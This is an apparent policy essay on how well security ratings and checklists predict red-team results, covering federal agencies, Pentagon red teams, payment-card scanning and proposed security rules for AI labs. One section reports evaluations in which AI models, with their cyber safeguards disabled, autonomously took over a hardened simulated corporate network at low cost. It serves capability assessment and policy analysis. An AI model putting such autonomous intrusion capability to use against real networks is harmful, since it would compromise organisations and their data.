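The prompt might not have stopped the team for much longer. The secret phase of the test ended before the team could try to get around it, but the team thought it could have done so through connections that employees had already opened, which would not have required another code. It also ran out of time to carry out its plan for the other sensitive system. Even so, the team did not get into either system, although it controlled the whole domain. But the operator had left many users without smartcard protection, and the team used their accounts to move around throughout the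 test.

Multifactor authentication, which appears on many security checklists, worked here even though nobody noticed the attack. An auditor can check it fairly directly by trying to log in. In the test described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, another automatic safeguard blocked two malicious files after an employee had opened them. Safeguards like these suit a checklist better than monitoring does, because they work whether or not somebody reads an alert and acts on it.

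## Do better ratings go with better test results?

Better ratings may go with better test results, but there appears to be no public study comparing the ratings of a group of federal agencies with their red-team results. The closest evidence uses reported incidents and insurance claims. Most of it suggests that organisations with higher scores or more safeguards fare better, but it rarely shows that the safeguards are the reason.

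### Why a list of break-ins can't settle it

Social Security's case shows that an agency can have a high score and still lose control of its network. It doesn't show whether this happens less often to well-rated agencies than to poorly rated ones. To find out, we need to know how many agencies in each group testers got into and how many they didn't. A list of penetrated agencies gives only the first of these numbers.

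For fiscal year 2022, inspectors general rated 8 large civilian agencies effective and 15 not effective. Suppose a red team had then attacked all 23. This table combines the real ratings with two invented sets of test results.

| Rating | Agencies | Hard test: penetrated | Hard test: held out | Easier test: penetrated | Easier test: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
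| Not effective | 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 3 |

In the hard test, the team gets into 22 of the 23 agencies, and the one it fails to get into is rated effective. But 8 of the 23 agencies have that rating, so even if the ratings had no connection to security, there would be a 35 percent chance of this happening. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the ratings are any good.

The harder test's result is also weak evidence that the ratings are worthless. In the easier test, with the same agencies and ratings, the team gets into 25 percent of the agencies rated effective and 80 percent of the others. A gap at least this large in favour of the effective agencies would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

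Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no result has one bit of uncertainty if both answers are equally likely, and less as one becomes more likely. When testers get into 22 of 23 agencies, the result has only 0.26 bits of uncertainty, so even a perfect rating couldn't provide more information than that. The actual ratings would provide about 0.07 bits in the hard test and 0.21 in the easier one. If the testers got into all 23, there would be no uncertainty, so even a perfect rating would provide no information about the result.

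The seven break-ins at eight agencies rated "effective" show that the rating doesn't mean an agency can keep out the kind of attacker in the hard test. But the effective agencies could still be safer than the others against weaker attackers. In the military's tests for fiscal year 2014, for example, some basic techniques worked less often even though red teams still got in.

### Measuring how badly an agency failed

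One remedy is to test agencies against attackers of several skill levels. Another is to record more than whether the red team got in:

- how long it took to control the domain
- how long the defenders took to notice
- how much effort and skill the attack needed
- which of its goals the team reached

A pass-or-fail test might fail two agencies that performed very differently. One could lose control of its domain in two days and notice nothing for three months, while the other could hold out for five weeks and isolate the first infected computer within an hour. Such a test would also fail both the water utility and the government organisation that CISA tested, although only the utility's staff caught the red team.

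These measures also have problems. An agency might lose control of its domain quickly but also notice quickly, and whether that is better than losing it slowly and noticing slowly depends on what the agency is protecting. If an attacker can copy the important data in an hour, noticing after two days is little better than noticing after two months. The speed of an attack also depends on the testers' instructions, because a team imitating patient spies will go slowly on purpose. If a 90-day test ends before anyone notices, the detection time should be recorded as "more than 90 days", because leaving such cases out of an average would make the worst defenders look better.

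### Which results become public

Even detailed test results would be misleading if the agencies tested were not typical. The Social Security Administration invited the Department of Homeland Security to test it. An agency might volunteer because it is confident, because it is worried, or because its managers take security seriously, and each reason would bias the comparison differently. Congress gave military commands less choice about being tested, so this problem is smaller for them.

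Publication adds another bias, because a break-in at a well-rated agency is more newsworthy. Suppose testers get into 5 of 20 well-rated agencies and 15 of 20 poorly rated ones, and all 5 break-ins at well-rated agencies become public but only 5 of the other 15 do. The public list then has 5 agencies of each kind, so the ratings look useless, even though testers got into the poorly rated agencies three times as often.

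Some published tests, such as SILENTSHIELD, can't go into the table because the agency is anonymous. Other tests differ too much to combine. At both Social Security in 2015 and the Census Bureau, testers failed from outside but succeeded from inside, so whether each agency passed depends on where the attack started. The two tests were also more than five years apart, and the rating system had changed in between.

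### An experiment with planted flaws

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a system with known flaws and seeing whether it passes. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, did this for online shops that take card payments. Most of these shops just have to fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pass a remote scan by a commercial company. Only the larger ones need an on-site audit.

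Researchers built a realistic online shop and planted 35 flaws in it. A remote scanner could in principle find 29 of these, and the card industry's rules required shops to fix 26 of the 29. They hired six scanning services, four of them on the industry's approved list. After each service's first scan, the researchers fixed only what the service required and then asked for another scan. All six services eventually certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

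| Scanning service | Approved by the industry? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

The last two columns don't add up to 29 because the services let some flaws pass, and some repairs removed more than one flaw. Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they used the same scanning system, although one cost $2,995 a year and the other $495.

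The services missed some flaws and certified the shop despite finding others. None noticed that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption. All six saw that its database was reachable from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, but only two insisted on a repair.

This is good evidence that a certificate can be a very poor indicator of security, since a shop with 7 of the flaws and a shop with 25 could both get one. But the experiment tested cheap automated scans, whereas in a federal evaluation people interview staff and inspect systems. Rahaman and colleagues did not study on-site audits, and nobody tried to break into the shop.

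They also ran a gentler set of 17 checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have made them lose their certification. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they couldn't confirm it. But the most common of these flaws, a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, doesn't let an attacker in by itself. It appeared on 63 percent of the sites, and an attacker would still need to get malicious code into one of those scripts. None of the sites had a database open to anyone with the default password.

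The website results also show that a pass-or-fail measure can hide larger differences. Of the 288 sites from the top of a popularity ranking, 82 percent had at least one disqualifying flaw, compared with 95 percent of the 105 from the bottom. The gap was wider for database ports left open to the internet, which 26 percent of the unpopular sites had and none of the popular ones did.

### Federal scores and reported incidents

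The most direct evidence on federal ratings comes from Pang and Tanriverdi's *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (2017). They compared the scores inspectors general gave 23 agencies with the number of security incidents those agencies reported for fiscal years 2012 to 2015. They compared each agency with itself in other years, so that permanent differences between agencies wouldn't distort the result, and adjusted for budget, staff numbers and security spending.

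Agencies reported fewer incidents in years when their scores were higher, with an estimated drop of about 0.8 percent for each extra point. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is half the size of the estimate, so the true effect could be close to zero. The link was clearer for phishing, malicious software, and lost or stolen equipment. For mishandled data, higher scores went with slightly more incidents.

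Pang and Tanriverdi were mainly studying old computer systems, and their model lets the effect of the score vary with how much an agency spends on new ones. The 0.8 percent figure strictly applies to an agency that spends nothing on new systems, but agencies spent an average of 23 percent of their IT budgets on them. The published numbers are too heavily rounded to work out the effect for an average agency. The method for calculating the uncertainty also works best with many years of data, but the study covered only four.

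Incident counts are a poor substitute for test results. About 30 percent of these incidents involved paper documents rather than computers. An agency that improves its monitoring will notice more attacks and may report more, which makes it look worse. Attacks that an agency doesn't notice are not counted, so the count would have left out the three takeovers that Social Security missed even if real attackers had carried them out.

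The count also depends on which incidents agencies must report. The government-wide total fell from 77,183 in fiscal year 2015 to 30,899 the next year, when OMB stopped requiring agencies to report incidents that had no impact on their operations. Even under the narrower rules, the total is a poor measure of serious break-ins, because GAO reported that only three of civilian agencies' 30,659 incidents in fiscal year 2022 were classed as major.

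### Cyber Essentials

The most favourable figures for a checklist come from Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the UK government. It covers five kinds of basic safeguard: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. At the basic level, organisations assess themselves and submit their answers for review. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

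The UK's technology department, DSIT, commissioned the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which cites insurance data for 2022 in which certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. On the day the evaluation came out, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that certified organisations were 92 percent less likely to claim, and that the government could now "prove" that the scheme helped.

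An effect that large is hard to dismiss, but "prove" is too strong, because certified organisations are unusual. Just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. In DSIT's survey, 76 percent of organisations that had used the scheme said they had taken precautions beyond what it required. Those precautions, or the kind of managers who take them, probably explain some of the difference in claims.

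Some biases may work against the scheme. Government contract requirements were the most common main reason for getting a first certificate, given by 35 percent of users, so many certified organisations may not have been especially careful to begin with. Users also rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. If they were more worried because they were more likely to be attacked, the claims data could understate the benefit.

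The evaluation can't resolve this, because DSIT considered the effect on successful attacks too difficult to quantify and relied largely on surveys of 606 users and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. Most users were confident that the safeguards protected them. But the uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, and DSIT thought they were probably overconfident.

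### Which safeguards go with fewer claims?

Insurers can compare safeguards with actual losses. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, that linked organisations' security measures to real incidents. The best predictors of incidents were how much of an organisation's network was exposed to attack and how quickly it installed patches.

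In one of the larger comparisons, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched claims to its clients' answers about their own security. Woods and Seymour report that organisations that used "hardening techniques", such as removing unneeded functions and tightening settings, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure was 2.92 for managing privileged accounts and 1.44 for multifactor authentication, the lowest of the eleven safeguards.

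That last result is surprising, because a Microsoft study found that multifactor authentication cut the risk of someone taking over an individual account by 99 percent. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may lose much of the benefit by introducing multifactor authentication inconsistently. That would fit the SILENTSHIELD test, where the agency had left two powerful accounts out of the system meant to protect them.

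The comparisons may also be unfair. In one study, 69 percent of ransomware victims with multifactor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. A login code doesn't help anyone restore encrypted files, so the organisations with multifactor authentication were probably better prepared in other ways. Differences in size can also distort comparisons. Among web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security measures explained only another 3 percent.

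Organisations that regularly ran response drills were also 13 percent less likely to suffer a material cyber event, according to a 2025 update from Marsh McLennan.

Woods and Seymour disclose that they were both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose own study was among the 18 they reviewed. That is a reason for some caution, but their main findings don't obviously help to sell insurance, since an IT team can install patches and close exposed services without buying anything from an insurer.

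How much these biases matter depends on what the rating is for. An insurer only needs to know that certified firms make fewer claims, even if that is only because careful managers tend to get certified. A regulator that wants to require the certificate needs to know that the safeguards themselves prevent attacks. Once the certificate is required, careless firms will get it too, and the difference in claims may shrink.

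The evidence doesn't show which kind of regulation gives the best security either. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US security rules for industries such as nuclear power, electricity and health care. There was too little public data on how well the regulated organisations performed to draw firm conclusions.

### What a better study would need

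A sound study would test all 23 agencies, or a random sample of them, instead of those that volunteer. The same team, without knowing the agencies' ratings, would attack each one from the same starting point and at two or more levels of skill. It would record the detailed measures described above, and the researchers would publish every result. They could use code names for the agencies as long as they published each agency's rating next to its test result.

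The ratings would have to be final before the tests began. Otherwise a rating might match the red-team result only because the inspector general had read that result. The researchers should also use the underlying scores instead of the two-way verdict, and adjust for the size of the network.

Even then, 23 agencies is a small number. Suppose testers got into 4 of the 8 effective agencies (50 percent) and 12 of the other 15 (80 percent). That difference would matter to a regulator, but a gap at least that large in the effective agencies' favour would appear by chance about 16 percent of the time. The researchers would probably have to repeat the tests over several years, or test individual bureaus and compare the results with bureau-level ratings.

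## What do red-team tests miss, and what do they cost?

Red teams miss whatever they lack the skill, time or permission to try. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has warned that its own teams fall short of the most capable foreign attackers, so a hostile state might break into a network that these teams could not. The tests are also expensive. In fiscal year 2020, one assessment during a military exercise generally cost $400,000 to $800,000. AI models can now carry out some attacks for a few hundred dollars or less, but the best evidence comes from a simulated network with no defenders.

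### What does a failed attack show?

A red team that breaks into a network shows that at least one route was open at the time, but closing that route doesn't make the network secure.

A failed attack is harder to interpret. Suppose a network has an 80 percent chance of having a usable route in, and a red team finds a route 60 percent of the time when one exists. If the team fails, the chance that a route exists is still about 62 percent. Failures by four independent teams would lower it to about 9 percent. Four failures by the same team would lower it less, because a team that doesn't know a technique will miss routes that require it each time.

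Even the testers can't always tell why an attack went badly. In fiscal year 2018, one Army red team took part in more than 200 events and more and more often needed extra time to reach its goals. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for that year attributed this partly to better defences and partly to the team having too little time to prepare its attacks. Only the first reason reflects an improvement in the networks' security.

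The weight given to the failed attempts to break into Social Security and the Census Bureau from outside should therefore depend on how capable the red teams were and how hard they tried.

### The Pentagon's doubts about its own red teams

DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2018 chapter that a gap remained between its red teams and advanced attackers. The best teams had more work than they could handle, some assessments went ahead without a red team because none was available, and many of the most skilled testers had left for commercial jobs with better pay or less travel.

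A year later, the gap was widening. According to the fiscal 2019 edition of DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, most red teams could imitate a moderately capable attacker at best, and none could routinely imitate an advanced state attacker. Several teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively, even though the National Security Agency had certified them.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* described the teams as still "stretched thin" in fiscal year 2021. Most exercises and tests lasted only one or two weeks. DOT&E had also set up long-running operations at six combatant commands so that testers could work slowly and quietly, as a foreign intelligence service would. But there were too few people to run them continuously, and DOT&E described them as more "part-time" than persistent.

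More staff would not have given red teams permission to cause realistic damage. The officials who ran military exercises seldom allowed it, for the understandable reason that a broken network could ruin the other training that the exercise was for. In fiscal 2019, most exercises and tests did not allow major disruption, so commanders could not find out whether their units would recover from it. DOT&E had been reporting this for more than a decade, and it warned in all three years that unrealistic tests could give military personnel a false sense of confidence.

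DOT&E asked for more money for red teams in the same documents, so it had a reason to stress their weaknesses. It also based its view of foreign attackers on intelligence that the public can't check. But its warning is believable because it makes DOT&E's own work look less reliable and because the shortages it described would limit any team.

If the warning is right, it casts doubt only on the tests that the defenders won. A takeover by an under-resourced team still shows that the system is vulnerable, and it suggests that a stronger attacker would have found the job easier. Even with these teams, cybersecurity was the most common survivability problem in the programs that DOT&E evaluated in fiscal 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s cybersecurity tests aren’t realistic, tough enough*.

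Some of those wins were probably real. DOT&E found in 2018 that defenders had become better at detecting red teams over the previous four years. In 2021, it reported that red teams had difficulty disrupting missions where well-trained staff actively defended a "zero trust" network, which checks every access request, even those from inside the network.

### How an organisation can arrange an easy test

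An organisation can make a red-team test easier to pass in several ways without lying. The simplest is to warn the defenders, who can then install overdue patches, put their best people on shift and watch for the attack. The network will then be better defended during the test than it usually is.

FedTech (2025), a trade magazine, describes advance notice as a normal part of penetration testing. It becomes a problem when an organisation presents a test announced in advance as evidence that it would notice a real intruder.

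Another way is to narrow the scope. Suppose a company hires a red team to steal one well-protected database within two weeks, starting from outside, and forbids it to phish employees. If the team fails, the company can truthfully announce that professional hackers tried to steal its data and couldn't, even though a real thief could have phished an employee or spent a month trying.

Limits set for legitimate reasons can have the same effect. Social Security kept its mainframes out of the 2015 test because they were fragile, but the public could not easily have distinguished that reason from a wish to avoid embarrassment. In fiscal 2021, the Pentagon's contracts with commercial cloud companies did not let it independently test the companies' infrastructure, even though the Pentagon stored highly sensitive classified data there. Some contractors offered to let Pentagon testers work alongside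 their own red teams. DOT&E welcomed this as a first step but said it was "not equivalent" to an independent test.

The organisation can also choose who attacks it. A testing firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to accept tight limits and phrase its findings gently. Online shops choose and pay the companies that scan them for the payment card industry. In an experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, all six scanning services certified a shop with serious flaws. The experiment did not show that they did so to keep customers, and some may have had poor software. A testing firm that also sells repairs can have the opposite incentive, because it profits from finding a lot to repair.

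### Do organisations fix what red teams find?

At its best, a red-team test leads to quick repairs. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E found several vulnerabilities at a major military command, whose leaders reported them to their superiors and made fixing them a top priority. The command fixed them all within 60 days, and the assessment team checked the repairs.

But leaders can also ignore a test. The Pentagon spent years installing the Joint Regional Security Stacks, equipment meant to protect its networks. Several assessments indicated that the stacks did not help against realistic attacks, yet DOT&E reported in 2019 that the department was still deploying them on its unclassified network to meet a schedule. Officials did act when testers also found serious problems with the version for the secret network. Those findings contributed to a decision to shut down the existing equipment, and the department's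 chief information officer delayed further installations until fiscal 2023, according to the fiscal 2020 edition of DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*.

The Defense Department's inspector general followed up on red-team findings in a 2020 audit (DODIG-2020-067). It recommended that U.S. Southern Command rank every unrepaired vulnerability from its red-team reports by risk and fix the most dangerous ones immediately. It also recommended that the command put any it couldn't fix at once into a plan of action and milestones, the same document agencies use when authorizing systems. Repairing what a red team finds can therefore depend on compliance paperwork.

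That recommendation and three others from the audit were still open in June 2026. The other three asked the Secretary of Defense to have someone determine how many red teams the department needs, what training they should have and which basic tools they should use. Some of the vulnerabilities from 2020 may have been fixed since then, and the open recommendations don't show how many remain. But six years is a long time to leave the staffing question unsettled when DOT&E had been reporting a shortage since 2018.

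More broadly, DoD OIG's summary of the department's cybersecurity audits found that 459 of 656 recommendations (70 percent) were still open in August 2020, the oldest dating from 2011. These recommendations came from audits, not red teams, and some were too recent for the department to have had much time to act on them. Still, the backlog suggests that the department is slow to fix security problems however it learns of them.

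Some flaws are more urgent than others. In 2019, DOT&E thought the department probably couldn't patch everything, because new vulnerabilities appeared faster than staff could handle them and attackers could exploit most of them within 30 days. It recommended using realistic attacks to decide which flaws put important missions at risk. That is a good use of a red team, but it only helps if someone has the authority to order the repairs and then checks that they work.

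### What a human red team costs

DOT&E's figure of $400,000 to $800,000 covers planning, the attack, analysis, the report, and support from red teams and intelligence specialists. The large exercises in which these assessments took place cost $8 million to $18 million each. The assessments made up about 3 percent of the yearly cost of the whole exercise program.

At those prices, testing each of the 23 large civilian agencies once would cost between $9 million and $18 million. This is only a rough guide, because a military assessment is usually short and can use an exercise that someone else has already organised. A quiet attack lasting several months, like SILENTSHIELD, would probably cost more.

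DOT&E said the return on this investment was large, because commands that regularly trained under cyberattack kept their missions going better and with fewer losses. This is plausible, but DOT&E was defending its own program, and the commands that trained most may also have taken security most seriously.

The Pentagon was at least as short of skilled people as it was of money. A department can approve a budget in a year, but training someone to imitate a foreign intelligence service takes much longer.

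### Cuts to the testers in 2025

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military positions. The office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, a defence official told DefenseScoop. The order cut the total by about half and the civilian staff by almost two-thirds. It also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposed the cuts.

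Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth said the change would save $300 million a year and cited an internal review that had found redundant work slowing the delivery of weapons. A letter about the cuts from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a USNI News report that the test office's budget was cut by 80 percent.

GAO later found that the changes had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. The office had lost many of the officials who assess individual programs. This finding covers all kinds of weapons testing, so it doesn't show how many cyber tests the military lost. Most of the red teams belong to the armed services, and the order did not disband them. But DOT&E had paid for many of their assessments and published the results, and a much smaller office will struggle to fund and publish as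 many.

CISA also lost testers in 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*, Christopher Chenoweth, a CISA contractor, said the Department of Government Efficiency had cut his entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people, and then a second red team the following week. CISA denied that it had "laid off" its red team but confirmed that it had ended contracts to save money and avoid duplicated work.

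Both accounts can be true, because a contractor can lose a job without CISA laying off an employee. CISA kept some capacity to publish results, though not necessarily to run tests. In August 2026, it described the attacks on a water utility and a government organisation. Geller (2026) called these attacks recent in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*. Two published tests don't show how many CISA runs in a year or how that number has changed since the contracts ended.

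### What changes when the attacker is an AI model?

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, belonged to a fictional company that did sensitive commercial research. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the builders had added strong security controls and had not planted a way in.

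| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

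Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public versions would do.
- Protective software ran on the computers, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
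- One of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the systems had no updates from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old equipment.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier, but the last may have made it harder in some ways. The SILENTSHIELD team relied partly on employees' mistakes, and Zero Energy had no employees. AISI also thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

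So it's hard to say whether the models would find it easier or harder to get through a live organisation's defences. The result is no evidence about whether its staff would catch them, because nobody in the test was trying to. A model that needs 15 hours might be stopped before it finishes if defenders react within 20 minutes, as the water utility's did, or it might learn to work more quietly.

Tests on real products also suggest that the models have limits. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, gave the model challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, "elite".

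The $168 can't be compared directly with DOT&E's $400,000 because it covers the use of the model but not the people who plan a test, write the report and make sure nothing important breaks. Those people matter more on a live network, where some systems may be too fragile to attack safely. An attacker that works unsupervised overnight would need tighter limits and someone ready to stop it.

Repeating an attack has become cheap. At $168 a run, 12 runs against each of the 23 large civilian agencies would cost about $46,000 in model use, though real networks are bigger and would probably take longer to attack. DOT&E said in 2018 that automated attacks could ease the shortage of red teams and allow continuous testing. At this price, an agency could repeat an attack after every major change to its network, or use models of different ability to see how skilled an attacker has to be.

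However, repeated failed attacks don't by themselves show that a network is secure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, a network that GPT-6 Astra took over in every completed run. Someone who had tested the network a hundred times with the older model might have concluded that it was secure, so a report of a failed AI attack needs to name the model and give the date.

The setup error also illustrates why people test live systems. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. But the error was in how someone had configured the network, which a design review would not necessarily have revealed.

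## What must AI labs show about their security today?

AI labs mostly have to show documents. California requires the largest developers to publish a description of how they protect their models. The main bill in Congress would add a yearly audit and, for the very largest developers, an outside judgement of whether the protection is good enough. Neither the California law nor the bill requires anyone to attack a lab's network and report what happened. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring this, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed that US law require such tests.

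### What the labs are protecting, and from whom

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab can't cancel them as it would a stolen password. Labs also want to protect their training methods, which could help a rival build a similar model. An intruder in the systems where a lab trains and runs its models could also tamper with a model.

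In 2024, the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the attackers a lab should usually be able to stop at each one.

| Level | Attackers the lab should usually stop | Typical size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
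| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

Like the Pentagon's attacker tiers, these levels describe performance. But RAND also listed the measures it thought a lab would need at each level, so a lab could claim Level 3 by installing them, without anyone having tested whether a criminal group could get in. RAND recommended hiring advanced outside red teams.

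RAND's attacker budgets date from before AI models could take over a simulated network for $168. If attacks keep getting cheaper, a small group may soon be able to do what RAND expected only of a large one. A lab that claims a security level should therefore date the claim and state its assumptions about attackers.

Level 5 would be hard to test, because even the Pentagon's red teams have struggled to imitate advanced state attackers. The Security Level 5 Task Force has been drafting a standard for it. If the standard relies on a list of controls, as NIST's catalogue does, assessors could check that a lab had each one, but they would struggle to find a red team good enough to test the lab's defenses.

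### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must include how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it stressed that developers would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face fines. A lab that promised to log every access to its weights and failed to do so could therefore be fined.

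But each lab decides what to promise, and vague commitments are harder to break than precise ones. The law doesn't require an outside audit, so state officials might learn of a broken promise only from a whistleblower or after a breach. Developers have to report unauthorised access to their model weights only if it leads to death or injury, so the state might never learn of a theft that causes neither.

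New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, and it also relies on a published framework.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce that duty from August 2026. Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. The code's measures include red-teaming of the developer's networks and premises, though signatories may use other measures that meet the same objectives.

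The code therefore calls for labs to test their defences by attacking them, but it sets no common standard for how hard the tests should be. OMB also set no such standard when agencies reported how many of their own penetration tests they had detected. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September.

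The bill's demands grow with the size of the developer. Revenue and spending on AI development count over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Threshold | Main evidence about security |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Reports of serious incidents, including access to weights |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published framework and a yearly audit |
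| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | A licensed organisation's judgement of adequacy |

The framework must explain how the developer carries out nine tasks. The seventh is, in full, "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". It doesn't specify a class of attacker or cover training methods. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and those requirements could be much more specific.

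Each year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework. Suppose a lab promises a quarterly review of who can access its weights. The auditor finds records of four reviews, and the lab passes, even if all four missed an old administrator account with a weak password. The auditor could still describe weaknesses in the lab's internal controls, but would mainly assess whether the lab had kept its promise.

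The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The bill doesn't separately require expertise in network security, which is a different skill. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

The developer would publish the audit but could redact details to protect its cybersecurity. Redaction is reasonable, since a list of open weaknesses would help attackers, but the public might not learn the most important findings. The bill is unclear about how much officials would see. One clause gives them a redacted copy, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version.

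### Who would judge whether the security is good enough?

A licensed "independent verification organization" would assess whether a very large developer's framework and other protections are adequate, and report at least every six months. This goes further than the audit, because the verifier could find a lab's promises too weak even if the lab had kept them all.

The verifier would judge security adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Officials make a similar trade-off when they sign a federal authorization to operate. Read literally, this standard could allow a very useful model to pass with weaker security than a less useful one.

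The bill also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The definition mentions how a developer stores a model, so a verifier could consider whether terrorists might steal the weights. A theft by a commercial rival would matter much less, unless it made such an incident more likely.

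Some of the rules would discourage lenient assessments. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it. The verifier would also have to describe any significant limits on its access in the assessment report. If a lab kept one network off limits, the verifier would have to record that, although the lab might be able to redact the passage in the public version.

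The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check earlier findings or repairs. That would help with the problem at U.S. Southern Command, where an audit found weaknesses that a red team had reported but nobody had fixed.

### Does the bill require a test by attack?

The bill never mentions penetration testing. It uses the word "red-teaming" once, in a section on state laws, where it means testing an AI model for catastrophic risks.

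The Under Secretary could still require attack tests, because the bill makes that office responsible for setting minimum requirements for assessments. Each applicant to be a verifier must also submit a plan of its methods, which the Under Secretary must find adequate before granting a licence. A verifier would have access to a developer's systems and could subcontract part of the work to specialists, so it could hire a red team. Whether it did would depend on the Under Secretary's rules, its own plan, and what the developer allowed, since developers may impose reasonable security protocols.

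States probably couldn't fill the gap. The bill would stop them from placing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside assessment of how developers manage catastrophic risks. A state law requiring an outside red team to try to steal a lab's weights would very likely fall into that area.

The duty to report incidents is stricter than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. But a lab can't report a breach it doesn't notice, and the Social Security Administration missed three takeovers in a row. A successful red team wouldn't normally trigger a report either, because the lab would have authorised the attack.

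### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

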